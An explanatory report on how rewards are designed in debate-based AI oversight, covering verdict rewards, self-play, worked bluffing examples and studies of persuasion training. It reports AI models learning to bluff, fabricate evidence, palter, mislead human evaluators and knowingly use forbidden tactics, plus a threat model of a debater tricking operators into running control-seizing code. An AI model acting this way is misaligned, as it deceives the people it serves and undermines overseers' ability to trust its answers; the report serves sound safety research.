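# Can AI debaters be rewarded for honest argument? The design of rewards in debate-based oversight

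## How debate training works and what each debater is paid for

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict sets the reward the systems learn from. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and later designs are mostly variations on theirs.

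Debate is needed because of the way developers train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The result can only be as good as the scoring. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard they are to score. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise when it is done well. The hardest to score are answers with a flaw too subtle for the person to find. A second system could point the flaw out, but then the person must judge whether the alleged flaw is real, which may take more criticism, and so on. In debate, two systems carry on this chain of criticism against each other.

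Many of the answers people most want are hard to check. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on research at New York University and Anthropic, gives the example of a new disease. A model might combine enough evidence to propose drug candidates better than any human could, but the proposals would be of little use if nobody knew whether to trust them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) add in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that people may be unable to judge even the justification that a superhuman system offers for its answer. A developer who trains on the judge's unaided opinion anyway will reward bad answers that the judge mistakes for good ones. Debate adds an opponent with an incentive to show the judge what is wrong with an answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) expresses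 the hope that the debaters will find and explain flaws that the judge would miss for lack of expertise, care or time.

### The 2018 proposal

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge follows a plain instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss.

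"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Because each debater attacks the point on which the other's case depends, the judge follows one line of argument and doesn't have to consider the others, such as the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska.

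Debate training depends on the claim, which Irving and colleagues call empirical, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, they hope that the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

Irving and colleagues also remark that "no one is forced to lie". Each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, whereas a lawyer or a competitive debater has to argue the assigned side. A debater can therefore always choose to be honest, but one that could win with a lie would still receive the full reward for it. Irving and colleagues list as a worry that training a system to be maximally convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. In their own experiments they assigned one player to lie, because a game between two honest players would not test whether honesty wins.

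### One training step

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind language model in this way on competition mathematics. A proposer gives an answer, and a critic attacks it.

The proposer receives a problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The critic sees the problem and the solution, but not the private reasoning, and writes a short critique. A weaker model, acting as judge, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge does this eight times independently, so a close case can produce a split vote.

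The votes become the reward:

r = (votes for the proposer) ÷ (all votes)

The proposer receives r and the critic receives 1 − r, so if six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Averaging eight votes gives a smoother signal than a single verdict, which could only give 1 or 0. The two rewards add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting one half from each would make it zero-sum, with rewards of 0.25 and −0.25 in this example, without changing which strategies earn the most. Some designs use the judge's stated confidence instead of a vote count. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a judge who is 75% confident in answer A gives A's debater a small positive reward and B's debater a small negative one. Kenton and colleagues also deduct reward for critiques over a word limit and for badly formatted output, but the verdict determines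 most of the reward.

The training algorithm then updates the model to make solutions and critiques that earned higher rewards more likely, and moves on to the next batch of problems. The judge does not change during training.

The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. A wrong answer that persuades the judge six times out of eight gets the same 0.75 as a correct one that persuades it equally often. A reward computed from the verdict alone is called a verdict reward. Researchers call the correct answer the ground truth. An experimenter may know it, but it is normally missing in the cases that oversight is meant for. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because it comes with an answer key, which they used in the debate runs only for measurement, not to compute the reward. The tasks they ultimately have in mind, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents,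 have no answer key. If a developer had one, they would train on it directly.

The proposer and the critic are the same model under different prompts, and the model learns from the results in both roles. This method, called self-play, was also used to train the systems that mastered Go and chess. Each batch is split roughly evenly between training in proposing and in criticising. Irving and colleagues favoured self-play because it keeps the opponents evenly matched and because each side faces a harder task as the other improves. Kenton and colleagues mention, however, that learning one role may interfere with learning the other.

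If self-play converges, the hope is that it converges near an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing its own. Suppose a critic facing a correct solution concedes, so all eight votes go to the proposer and the critic earns 0. If inventing a flaw would have swung two of those votes, the critic could have earned 0.25, so conceding is not its best reply and the pair is not an equilibrium. Whether the equilibria of a given debate game are honest therefore depends on what the judge can be persuaded to believe, and the claim that they are honest needs a separate argument.

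### Debate without an opponent

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer and the judge, often after asking questions, accepts or rejects it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) assigned the consultant an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. They meant this to imitate a bad case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They also examined open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and open debate, where one debater chooses its answer and the other must oppose it.

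The open versions allow a fairer comparison. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that a consultant forced to defend an answer it would not endorse is artificially weak, so debate can look good just because the consultant is weak. In their version of consultancy, the proposer writes a solution and argues for it as in their debates, and the only difference is that there is no critic.

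### What remains after training

Most of the debate is needed only during training. Irving and colleagues noted that a trained system can stop once it has stated its answer, without running the argument. In the post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares its title with the paper it accompanies, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first response at deployment. The critic exists to make the training reward accurate, and they mostly do not mind what it does to achieve that. They compare it to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie.

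In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, by contrast, a person uses the debate itself to get an answer. They read it and should leave the question at 50–50 unless one side has made a fully satisfactory case. A lie in a critique therefore reaches that person while they are deciding.

### What "winning" can mean

Saying that a debater "cares about the outcome" can mean several different things. For example, a debate might be over whether answer A or answer B is correct.

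The experimenter may assign a debater an answer and reward it when the judge picks that answer. If the answer is false, every honest move makes the debater less likely to be rewarded.

A debater may instead be rewarded for winning, whatever answer it defends. For example, a proposer that writes its own solution and receives r gains nothing from defending A in particular, and would switch to B if the judge were more likely to accept B. Such a debater has an incentive to argue for the truth to the extent that the truth persuades the judge, and most reward designs try to use this incentive.

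The critic in Kenton and colleagues' set-up is closer to the debater with an assigned answer, even though nobody tells it to defend a falsehood, because its reward rises only when the judge rejects the solution. When the solution is correct, the critic can either lose honestly or try to mislead the judge. Under one version of its prompt, which told it to confirm correct solutions, it often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. The 2018 remark that no one is forced to lie was about a game in which both sides choose their answers, and it applies poorly to a critic whose reward is 1 − r.

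Finally, a debater may want some effect in the world beyond the debate. It might want A accepted because of what people will do once they believe A, or it might act outside the debate to secure the verdict. Michael Cohen, in *The “AI Debate” Debate*, worries about a debater that tricks its operator into running code that seizes control and decides the debate in that debater's favour. The reply in the discussion below *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* is that making a system want only to be picked as the winner, and only through words, is a problem for any advanced AI and has to be dealt with separately. On this view, the problem specific to debate is ensuring that systems with that one aim convince people only of safe and useful things. A reward formula like r and 1 − r can help with this second problem, but it does little to constrain a system that wants something other than the reward.

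### What "honest" can mean

"Honesty" is also ambiguous. It can mean giving a true final answer, making sincere statements throughout the debate, or avoiding misleading selection, where a speaker says only true things but chooses them to leave a false impression.

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen, in which one debater names Lemma 23.8 as the first mistake. In a variation on this case, the theorem is true, but the written proof of Lemma 23.8 has a gap that an expert could repair, and both debaters know this. Asked whether the theorem is true, the proposer says yes and walks the judge through the sound chapters, but skips the lemma. Its answer is true and it believes everything it says, yet the judge comes away thinking that the written proof is complete. The critic lies by declaring the lemma false, but the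 proposer's answer is still true. If instead the theorem is false and neither debater has noticed, the proposer can be sincere in every line, hide nothing, and still give a wrong answer.

In this report, honest argument means asserting only what one believes and not trying to create a false belief by selection or framing. It concerns a debater's conduct and is separate from whether the answer is correct, which only the ground truth can settle.

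Misleading selection is the hardest of these failures to detect because it requires no false statements. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites earlier experiments with human consultants in which many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues gave two programs an image of a handwritten digit and let them take turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. Neither could lie about a pixel, so the dishonest player could mislead only by selection, for example by revealing the pixels of a 5 that would also fit an 8. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the players committed to their digits in advance and chose the six pixels between them, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. This suggests that an opponent who also selects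 evidence is a strong but incomplete remedy when the evidence cannot be faked.

Researchers differ on how much of this the reward must secure. Buhl and colleagues require that both debaters be honest when each plays its best strategy, so that no dishonest answer would earn a higher reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton require only that the proposer's first response be correct and aligned. If the critic fabricates flaws while the proposer's answers keep improving, the debate meets only the second standard.

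## Why paying for persuasion rewards any argument that works

Let x be a question and m everything a debater tells the judge about it. Let J(x, m) be the probability that the judge, having read m, accepts the debater's answer. The verdict reward is then

r = J(x, m)

This formula does not include the ground truth, so a false answer earns as much as a true one that persuades the judge equally well, as with the eight votes in the mathematics experiment. Adding an opponent's arguments as an input to J would not change this. Truth can affect the reward only through the judge, for instance if true answers are easier to defend.

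Rewarding persuasion produces dishonest systems only if three conditions hold. The judge must err on some inputs, the system must be able to find them, and training must strengthen whatever earned a reward, including arguments that won because the judge erred.

### Testing the premises

Judges make mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), participants judged questions that call for expert knowledge about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Hearing a single expert argue for one answer did not improve their accuracy, which was 51.25% before and 48.75% after.

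However, a judge's errors do little harm if training never leads a model to them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does so without anyone intending it. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. A program that imitated human ratings supplied the question-answering model's reward. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest of a problem's tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The researchers then paid people to judge the outputs, with a bonus for being right and a limit of three minutes per answer or ten per program.

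Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed the share that were correct. People also became worse at spotting errors. On the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a reward based on general user preferences. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

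The question-answering model had learned to pick out misleading fragments of the passage and to invent more plausible evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code, so people relied on running tests. Its wrong programs often passed every test they wrote, though none of those tests had been used in training. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the human evaluator accepted only the trained model's program.

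None of this requires a model to understand its judge, because training is in effect a search for whatever the judge rewards. The search will miss judging errors that only very unusual arguments trigger, so the second premise is more likely to hold for common weaknesses than for rare ones.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that bears on the third premise. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the reward, not reinforcement learning in general. But their evaluators worked alone and in a hurry, and they had no critic to point out the paragraph that the model had left out, as a critic in a debate is supposed to do. The later Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues included a one-player baseline with an AI judge, where the reward also rose while accuracy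 fell.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used a reward very close to the formula above. Their cases were 1,221 criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One language model acted as prosecutor and sent three messages to another, the juror, which gave its probability of convicting after each. The reward was the juror's final probability minus its initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so Wei and colleagues could count any claim about evidence that the list didn't support as a fabrication.

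A small prosecutor was trained for 100 steps against a stubborn juror whose probability started at 10%. The average increase it produced in that probability rose from 0.49 to 0.86, while its fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. A more sceptical juror made the fabrication worse. The prosecutor used false information in 73% of games after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one.

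Wei and colleagues also tried to discourage forbidden tactics before this training began. They described the permitted and forbidden tactics in the prompt and fine-tuned the prosecutor on 614 transcripts that contained no forbidden ones. In the most successful case, this cut the number of forbidden tactics per game by 45.1%. The models quickly returned to these tactics once training on the juror's verdict started. In some cases, a model correctly identified a tactic as forbidden in its private reasoning and then used it in its message.

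The third premise needs a qualification. This training typically compares several outputs for the same question and reinforces those with higher rewards, so a dishonest argument has to earn more than the honest arguments the system could have made instead. Wei and colleagues found that false information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger change in the juror's belief, but plain logical argument was also associated with a larger change. A system with a good honest case may therefore have no incentive to abandon it. The incentive to argue dishonestly is strongest when the honest case is weak, and the honest case is weakest when the system does not know the answer.

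Their experiment does not show what would happen in a debate. The prosecutor had to argue for conviction whatever the evidence, and no defence counsel was there to object that an item was not on the list.

### A worked example with one speaker

Suppose a single speaker answers questions and gets a reward of 1 when the judge accepts an answer and 0 otherwise. It can solve 60% of the questions, and the judge accepts its correct answers 90% of the time. On the other 40%, it can admit that it doesn't know, which gets no reward, or it can bluff by making up an answer and arguing for it skilfully. The judge accepts 80% of these bluffs. For simplicity, every bluff is wrong.

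Admitting ignorance: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

Bluffing: (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.86

The bluffing speaker gets no more questions right, but it earns 0.32 more on average. Some changes to the judge or the payments reverse this ranking and others do not:

| Change | Admitting ignorance | Bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Judge accepts every correct answer | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Judge accepts only 20% of bluffs | 0.54 | 0.62 |
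| Judge accepts no bluffs | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| "I don't know" earns 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| "I don't know" earns 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Judge accepts 20% of bluffs, and "I don't know" earns 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| A rejected answer costs 5 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

A better judge makes bluffing less rewarding but does not remove the incentive. As long as admitting ignorance earns nothing, a debater gains by bluffing whenever the bluff has a chance of being accepted, and even with a perfect judge the two options only tie. For "I don't know" to be the better choice, its reward has to exceed b, the probability that a bluff succeeds. Penalizing rejected answers also works if the penalty exceeds b ÷ (1 − b), which is 4 in this example.

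Improving the judge still matters, because it makes the reward for declining to answer easier to set. When bluffs succeed 80% of the time and correct answers 90%, only a reward between 0.80 and 0.90 works. Below that range the speaker bluffs, and above it the speaker does best by never answering. If bluffs succeed only 20% of the time, any reward between 0.20 and 0.90 works. But nobody can measure how often the judge accepts wrong answers without some ground truth.

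The example also assumes that the judge accepts correct answers more often than bluffs. If correct answers are hard to follow and the judge accepts only 70% of them, the speaker earns more by giving a skilled wrong answer to every question (0.80) than by answering correctly where possible and bluffing elsewhere (0.74).

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Benchmark graders have the answer key, so a guess earns a point only when it is right. If debaters are rewarded for winning the judge's verdict, a guess is rewarded whenever the judge believes it, which can be much more often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large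 Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. That training also relied on verifiable answers.

### Lying, indifference and misleading selection

Bluffing is only one way to be dishonest. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether a phone supports 5G. If the assistant has information that the phone doesn't but says that it does, it is lying. If it has no information and says yes because customers like to hear yes, it is indifferent to the truth, since it would have given the same answer either way. In misleading selection, also called paltering, the assistant says something true, such as that the phone "works on every major network", and lets the customer wrongly conclude that it supports 5G.

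Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured all three in a simulated shop. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |correlation between what the model believes and what it claims|

where "believes" means the probability the model assigns to a statement when asked about it separately. A sincere speaker has a correlation near 1 and a consistent liar one near −1. Both score close to 0 on the index, because the liar's claims still depend on its beliefs. A score near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs.

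Liang and colleagues compared models before and after training to satisfy users. When the models had information that a product lacked the feature the user wanted, they claimed it had the feature in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When they had no information, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The index rose by 0.285. The models' beliefs, measured separately, had not worsened by a similar amount, so the training seems to have weakened the link between beliefs and claims more than it reduced the accuracy of the beliefs.

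A judge with a better fact-checker would catch the lie about 5G. It would also catch the indifferent answer if the phone turned out to lack 5G, or if the checker required evidence for every claim. But it would pass the paltering answer, "works on every major network", because the sentence is true. This matters because Liang and colleagues estimated that the harm paltering did to users' purchases nearly doubled after training. Unsupported claims had done similar harm before training, and that harm hardly changed.

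One experiment gives a rough idea of how much persuasion would survive fact-checking. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the researchers told GPT-4o to argue for the theory, belief in it rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they also told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief rose by 4.55 points, and the share of plainly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. False claims therefore seem to account for most, but not all, of the original increase. The rest must come from some mixture of the remaining false claims and accurate claims selected to support a theory that was usually false, but the experiment does not separate the two.

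It also matters where the fact-checking happens. Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutor to recognise fabricated evidence, and it became almost perfect at this but used about as many forbidden tactics as before. The reward for using them had not changed. When a separate model audited each transcript and deducted 0.3 from the reward for every type of forbidden tactic it found, the number of forbidden tactics fell by more than half, but the prosecutor became much less persuasive than under the unpenalised reward. The deductions worked better against pressure and threats than against distortions of the evidence.

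Wei and colleagues also showed the prosecutor its own fabrications and asked whether they were true. As training went on, the prosecutor became more likely to accept a given fabrication as real evidence, especially when asked in the middle of the trial. Some of the fabrication was therefore closer to self-deception or confusion than to deliberate lying, but a reward based on the verdict reinforces it either way.

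### Political arguments and sales pitches

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared in *Science*, is the largest study of AI persuasion. It covered 19 language models and nearly 77,000 British adults. In the main experiments, a chatbot tried to persuade participants of a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, mostly with a web-searching model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

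One of their methods resembles a verdict reward. They trained a program to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, then at each turn chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least a dozen candidates. With open-source Llama models, this increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Asking a model to concentrate on facts and evidence reduced accuracy more. It was the most persuasive of eight prompting strategies, but the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a model that runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws and making up claims".

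The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the study, the number of claims predicted persuasion, and counting the inaccurate ones separately did not improve the prediction. This is a milder problem than a reward that favours falsehood. Still, rewarding a system for making more claims gives it no incentive to leave out false ones unless someone penalises them.

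This is indirect evidence about debate. The participants gave opinions on policy questions, which often had no correct answer. The researchers also assigned the model's position, and nobody argued the other side.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write competing pairs of sales pitches, election messages and social-media posts, and 20 simulated members of the public chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages. After one version of this training, a Qwen model's social-media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. For a Llama model's election messages, the win rate was 54.9% and the share containing disinformation rose from 5.08% to 6.41%. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

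These are large relative increases from low starting points, and they did not occur in every case. The Llama model's social-media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. One Qwen model misrepresented products more often after training but hardly won more sales, so the audience was probably not rewarding the misrepresentation. The study suggests that having a rival is not enough to keep a speaker honest. But it lacked two things that debate depends on. The rivals never replied to each other, and the audience chose what it liked without being told to work out which message was true.

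### When persuasion and accuracy rise together

One objection is that good arguments tend to be persuasive because they are good, so a system trained to persuade should mostly learn to reason better. There is some evidence for this. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same conversational training and found that the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

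Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, tested the idea more directly. Two copies of a model read a story and defended opposite answers to a question about it, before a judge who had not read the story. The researchers wrote 35 debating instructions, such as "You use logical deduction to win debates" and "You lie", and improved them over 20 generations by discarding the weaker half and having a model write variations on the rest. One version of the experiment kept the instructions that won the most debates, while the other kept those that, working in pairs, best helped the judge reach the correct answer.

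On new questions, the instructions selected for winning often did as well as or better than those selected for accuracy. Their performance also dropped less between the training questions and the new ones, by up to 13.94 percentage points. In one setting, the correlation between an instruction's competitive rating and the judge's accuracy was 0.892.

This result is evidence against the view that rewarding persuasion must damage accuracy, but it is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. The correlation comes from the smallest model and ten questions. It also covers every family of instructions, including one that the researchers deliberately kept bad, which could inflate it because incoherent arguments neither win debates nor inform a judge. The models' weights never changed, so the search was much narrower than in reinforcement learning. In the example run the researchers describe,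 instructions based on deception overtook those based on rationality in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone because it can encourage deception.

A correlation between persuasion and accuracy also doesn't show that the reward favors honesty. Suppose the speaker in the worked example improves from solving 60% of the questions to solving 80%, and bluffs on the rest. Its reward rises from 0.86 to 0.88 and its accuracy rises by 20 points, but bluffing still earns more reward than admitting ignorance on every question it can't solve. Such improvement could hide the problem for as long as the system can still make easy gains in ability.

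The objection would be stronger if the truth were more persuasive, other things being equal. Costello and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Large changes were more common when the model argued for the truth. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

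Honest argument also did well when it came last. After the conversations promoting a theory, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. However, those participants knew which conversation to trust, while a debate judge has to work that out from the arguments.

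## The argument that competition makes honesty the winning strategy

Supporters of debate argue that an opponent who can object changes which arguments earn the most. Their argument goes back to Irving and colleagues and has four premises:

1. A debater may defend any answer.
2. Against a capable opponent, a true answer is easier to defend than a false one.
3. The judge's verdict follows the exchange, so the side with the better case wins.
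4. Training finds the strategy that wins most often.

Therefore, debaters paid only to win will argue honestly.

The argument that competition makes honesty the winning strategy depends on four assumptions. The first is that debaters choose which answer to defend, since a debater assigned a falsehood has to mislead the judge or lose. The second is that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Otherwise, free choice only lets a debater pick the most defensible falsehood. The third is that the verdict depends on the debate. If it depends on what the judge believed beforehand, a better case earns no extra reward. The fourth is that training finds the best strategy, which it may not do. Irving and colleagues worry, for instance, that two honest debaters could forget how to expose lies, after which one of them could go back to lying and win for a while.

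### How well the truth has to do

The judge does not have to be right every time. For a given question, let T be the probability that the judge accepts the best case for the true answer when the opponent replies as well as it can. Let F be the same probability for the best case for a false answer. A debater that chooses its own answer earns more by choosing the true one whenever

T > F

Debate rewards honesty when the judge accepts true answers more often than false ones. A judge who accepts 60% of true answers and 40% of false ones meets this condition despite making many mistakes, while one who accepts 98% of true answers and 99% of false ones rewards falsehood. The condition has to hold on each question, not just on average, because a debater that can recognise the questions where the judge accepts false answers more often will lie on those and tell the truth on the rest.

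Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, turn this comparison into a measure, the agent score difference:

ASD = log T − log F

Here T is the probability that the judge gives to the answer a system defends when that answer is true, and F is the probability the judge gives when it is false. If T is 0.8 and F is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A positive difference means that a system earns more by defending a true answer.

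Most debate experiments report the judge's accuracy instead, which can be misleading. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever a single system says. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be right equally often. But T and F are both 1, so the system would have lost nothing by lying.

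The two measures agree when identical debaters defend opposite answers and speak simultaneously. The judge then reads the same transcript whichever debater has the true answer, so F = 1 − T, and a debater earns more by defending the truth if the judge leans towards it. In a small test with 100 questions, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that debate favoured the truth more than their one-speaker methods did. However, they told models to defend the wrong answers, and a model trained to win might argue for them more persuasively.

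### The worked example with an opponent

The speaker in the earlier example could solve 60% of the questions and had to admit ignorance or bluff on the rest. If it faces an opponent that attacks every answer, the judge accepts 10% of bluffs instead of 80%, because the opponent exposes most of them. The opponent also raises some unfounded doubts, so the judge accepts 80% of correct answers instead of 90%.

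Admitting ignorance: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Bluffing: (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.52

| | One speaker | With an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for admitting ignorance | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Reward for bluffing | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Gain from bluffing | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Rewards for "I don't know" that make honesty pay | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.80 |

Without an opponent, on a question the speaker can solve, a correct answer earns 0.90 and a made-up one earns 0.80. With an opponent, they earn 0.80 and 0.10. The judge is worse at recognising correct answers when there is an opponent, but the advantage of giving one grows from 0.10 to 0.70.

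On the other questions, bluffing still earns slightly more reward. A developer can now fix this without knowing the acceptance rates precisely, since any reward for "I don't know" between 0.10 and 0.80 works. Irving and colleagues want the judge to give such a reward only if the debater successfully argues that its ignorance is justified. Otherwise, the debater could claim ignorance about everything.

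If "I don't know" earns 0.50, the same as a draw, a debater who admits ignorance earns 0.68 overall and one who bluffs earns 0.52. Bluffing becomes worthwhile again when the judge accepts more than half of the bluffs.

This threshold also gives a minimum standard for the opponent. Say the judge rejects every bluff whose flaw the opponent finds and accepts 80% of the others, as before. If the opponent finds a share q of the flaws, a bluff succeeds with probability

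0.8 × (1 − q)

Bluffing earns more on average than the 0.50 for saying "I don't know" when q, the chance that the opponent finds the flaw, is below 0.375. The opponent can therefore miss up to five flaws in eight before bluffing becomes the better strategy. If "I don't know" earned only 0.20, the opponent would have to find three quarters of the flaws to prevent this. A debater that learns to hide flaws faster than its opponent learns to find them will eventually earn more by bluffing.

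### Why a lie might be harder to defend

Irving and colleagues give an example in which the truth has a clear advantage. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. If her total is wrong, either the two counts do not add up to it, which the judge can check, or at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong count, Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge can test whether that number is prime.

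If Alice lies, she has to give a new false count at every step, and she eventually contradicts a simple test. Bob only has to point out the false counts, and if Alice's counts are all correct, he has none to point out. More generally, Irving and colleagues prove that perfectly played debates can settle every problem in PSPACE with a judge who needs only a moderate amount of time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation takes extremely long. They call this an analogy, because people are not algorithms and most arguments do not divide into steps so neatly.

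*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee. In its protocol, breaking claims down honestly and correctly is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. The guarantee holds for each individual question, so it applies even to a debater that can tell which questions would be good to lie about. The protocol can ask for human judgements but uses no information about how people reach them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no protocol with this restriction can reliably find a flawed sub-claim with substantially fewer queries.

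Both results assume that a false conclusion contains a false part that the opponent can find. An obfuscated argument breaks this assumption because neither debater can feasibly locate its flaw.

### Feature debates

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simpler game in which each debater's best strategy can be calculated. The world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question is a function f of those features, and the correct answer is the value of f, also between 0 and 1. Both debaters see the whole world and each name an answer. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. They never lie about a feature, because the judge could check it and penalise the lie.

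The judge starts out knowing how likely each possible world is. After the debate, the judge's belief b is the average value of f across the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by how likely they are. The judge makes no allowance for the debaters having chosen which features to reveal. If the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, the first one's reward is

|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

and the second one's is the negative of this. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the best strategies always lead to the correct answer.

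A debate is provably truth-promoting if f depends on no more than N features, because either debater can then reveal every relevant feature without help, and the opponent cannot prevent it. If f depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as large as possible.

A few small cases show why. In each of the first three, the features are switches that are either on (1) or off (0).

The question is whether switches 1 and 2 are both on. They are, but the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be on or off, and so starts with a belief of 1/4 that both are on. Each debater has two turns, which is enough to reveal both switches. The honest debater answers 1 and reveals them, which raises the judge's belief to 1. Against an opponent who answered 0, the honest debater earns |1 − 0| − |1 − 1| = 1.

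**An unfair question.** The question is whether three switches are all on, and each debater has one turn. All three are on again. The honest debater reveals one, which raises the judge's belief from 1/8 to 1/4, and the opponent reveals an irrelevant switch. The honest debater earns |1/4 − 0| − |1/4 − 1| = −1/2, so the false answer wins. Proving a "yes" takes three turns, while the opponent only has to avoid revealing any of the three switches. The best answer for either debater is 1/4, because that is what the judge will believe at the end.

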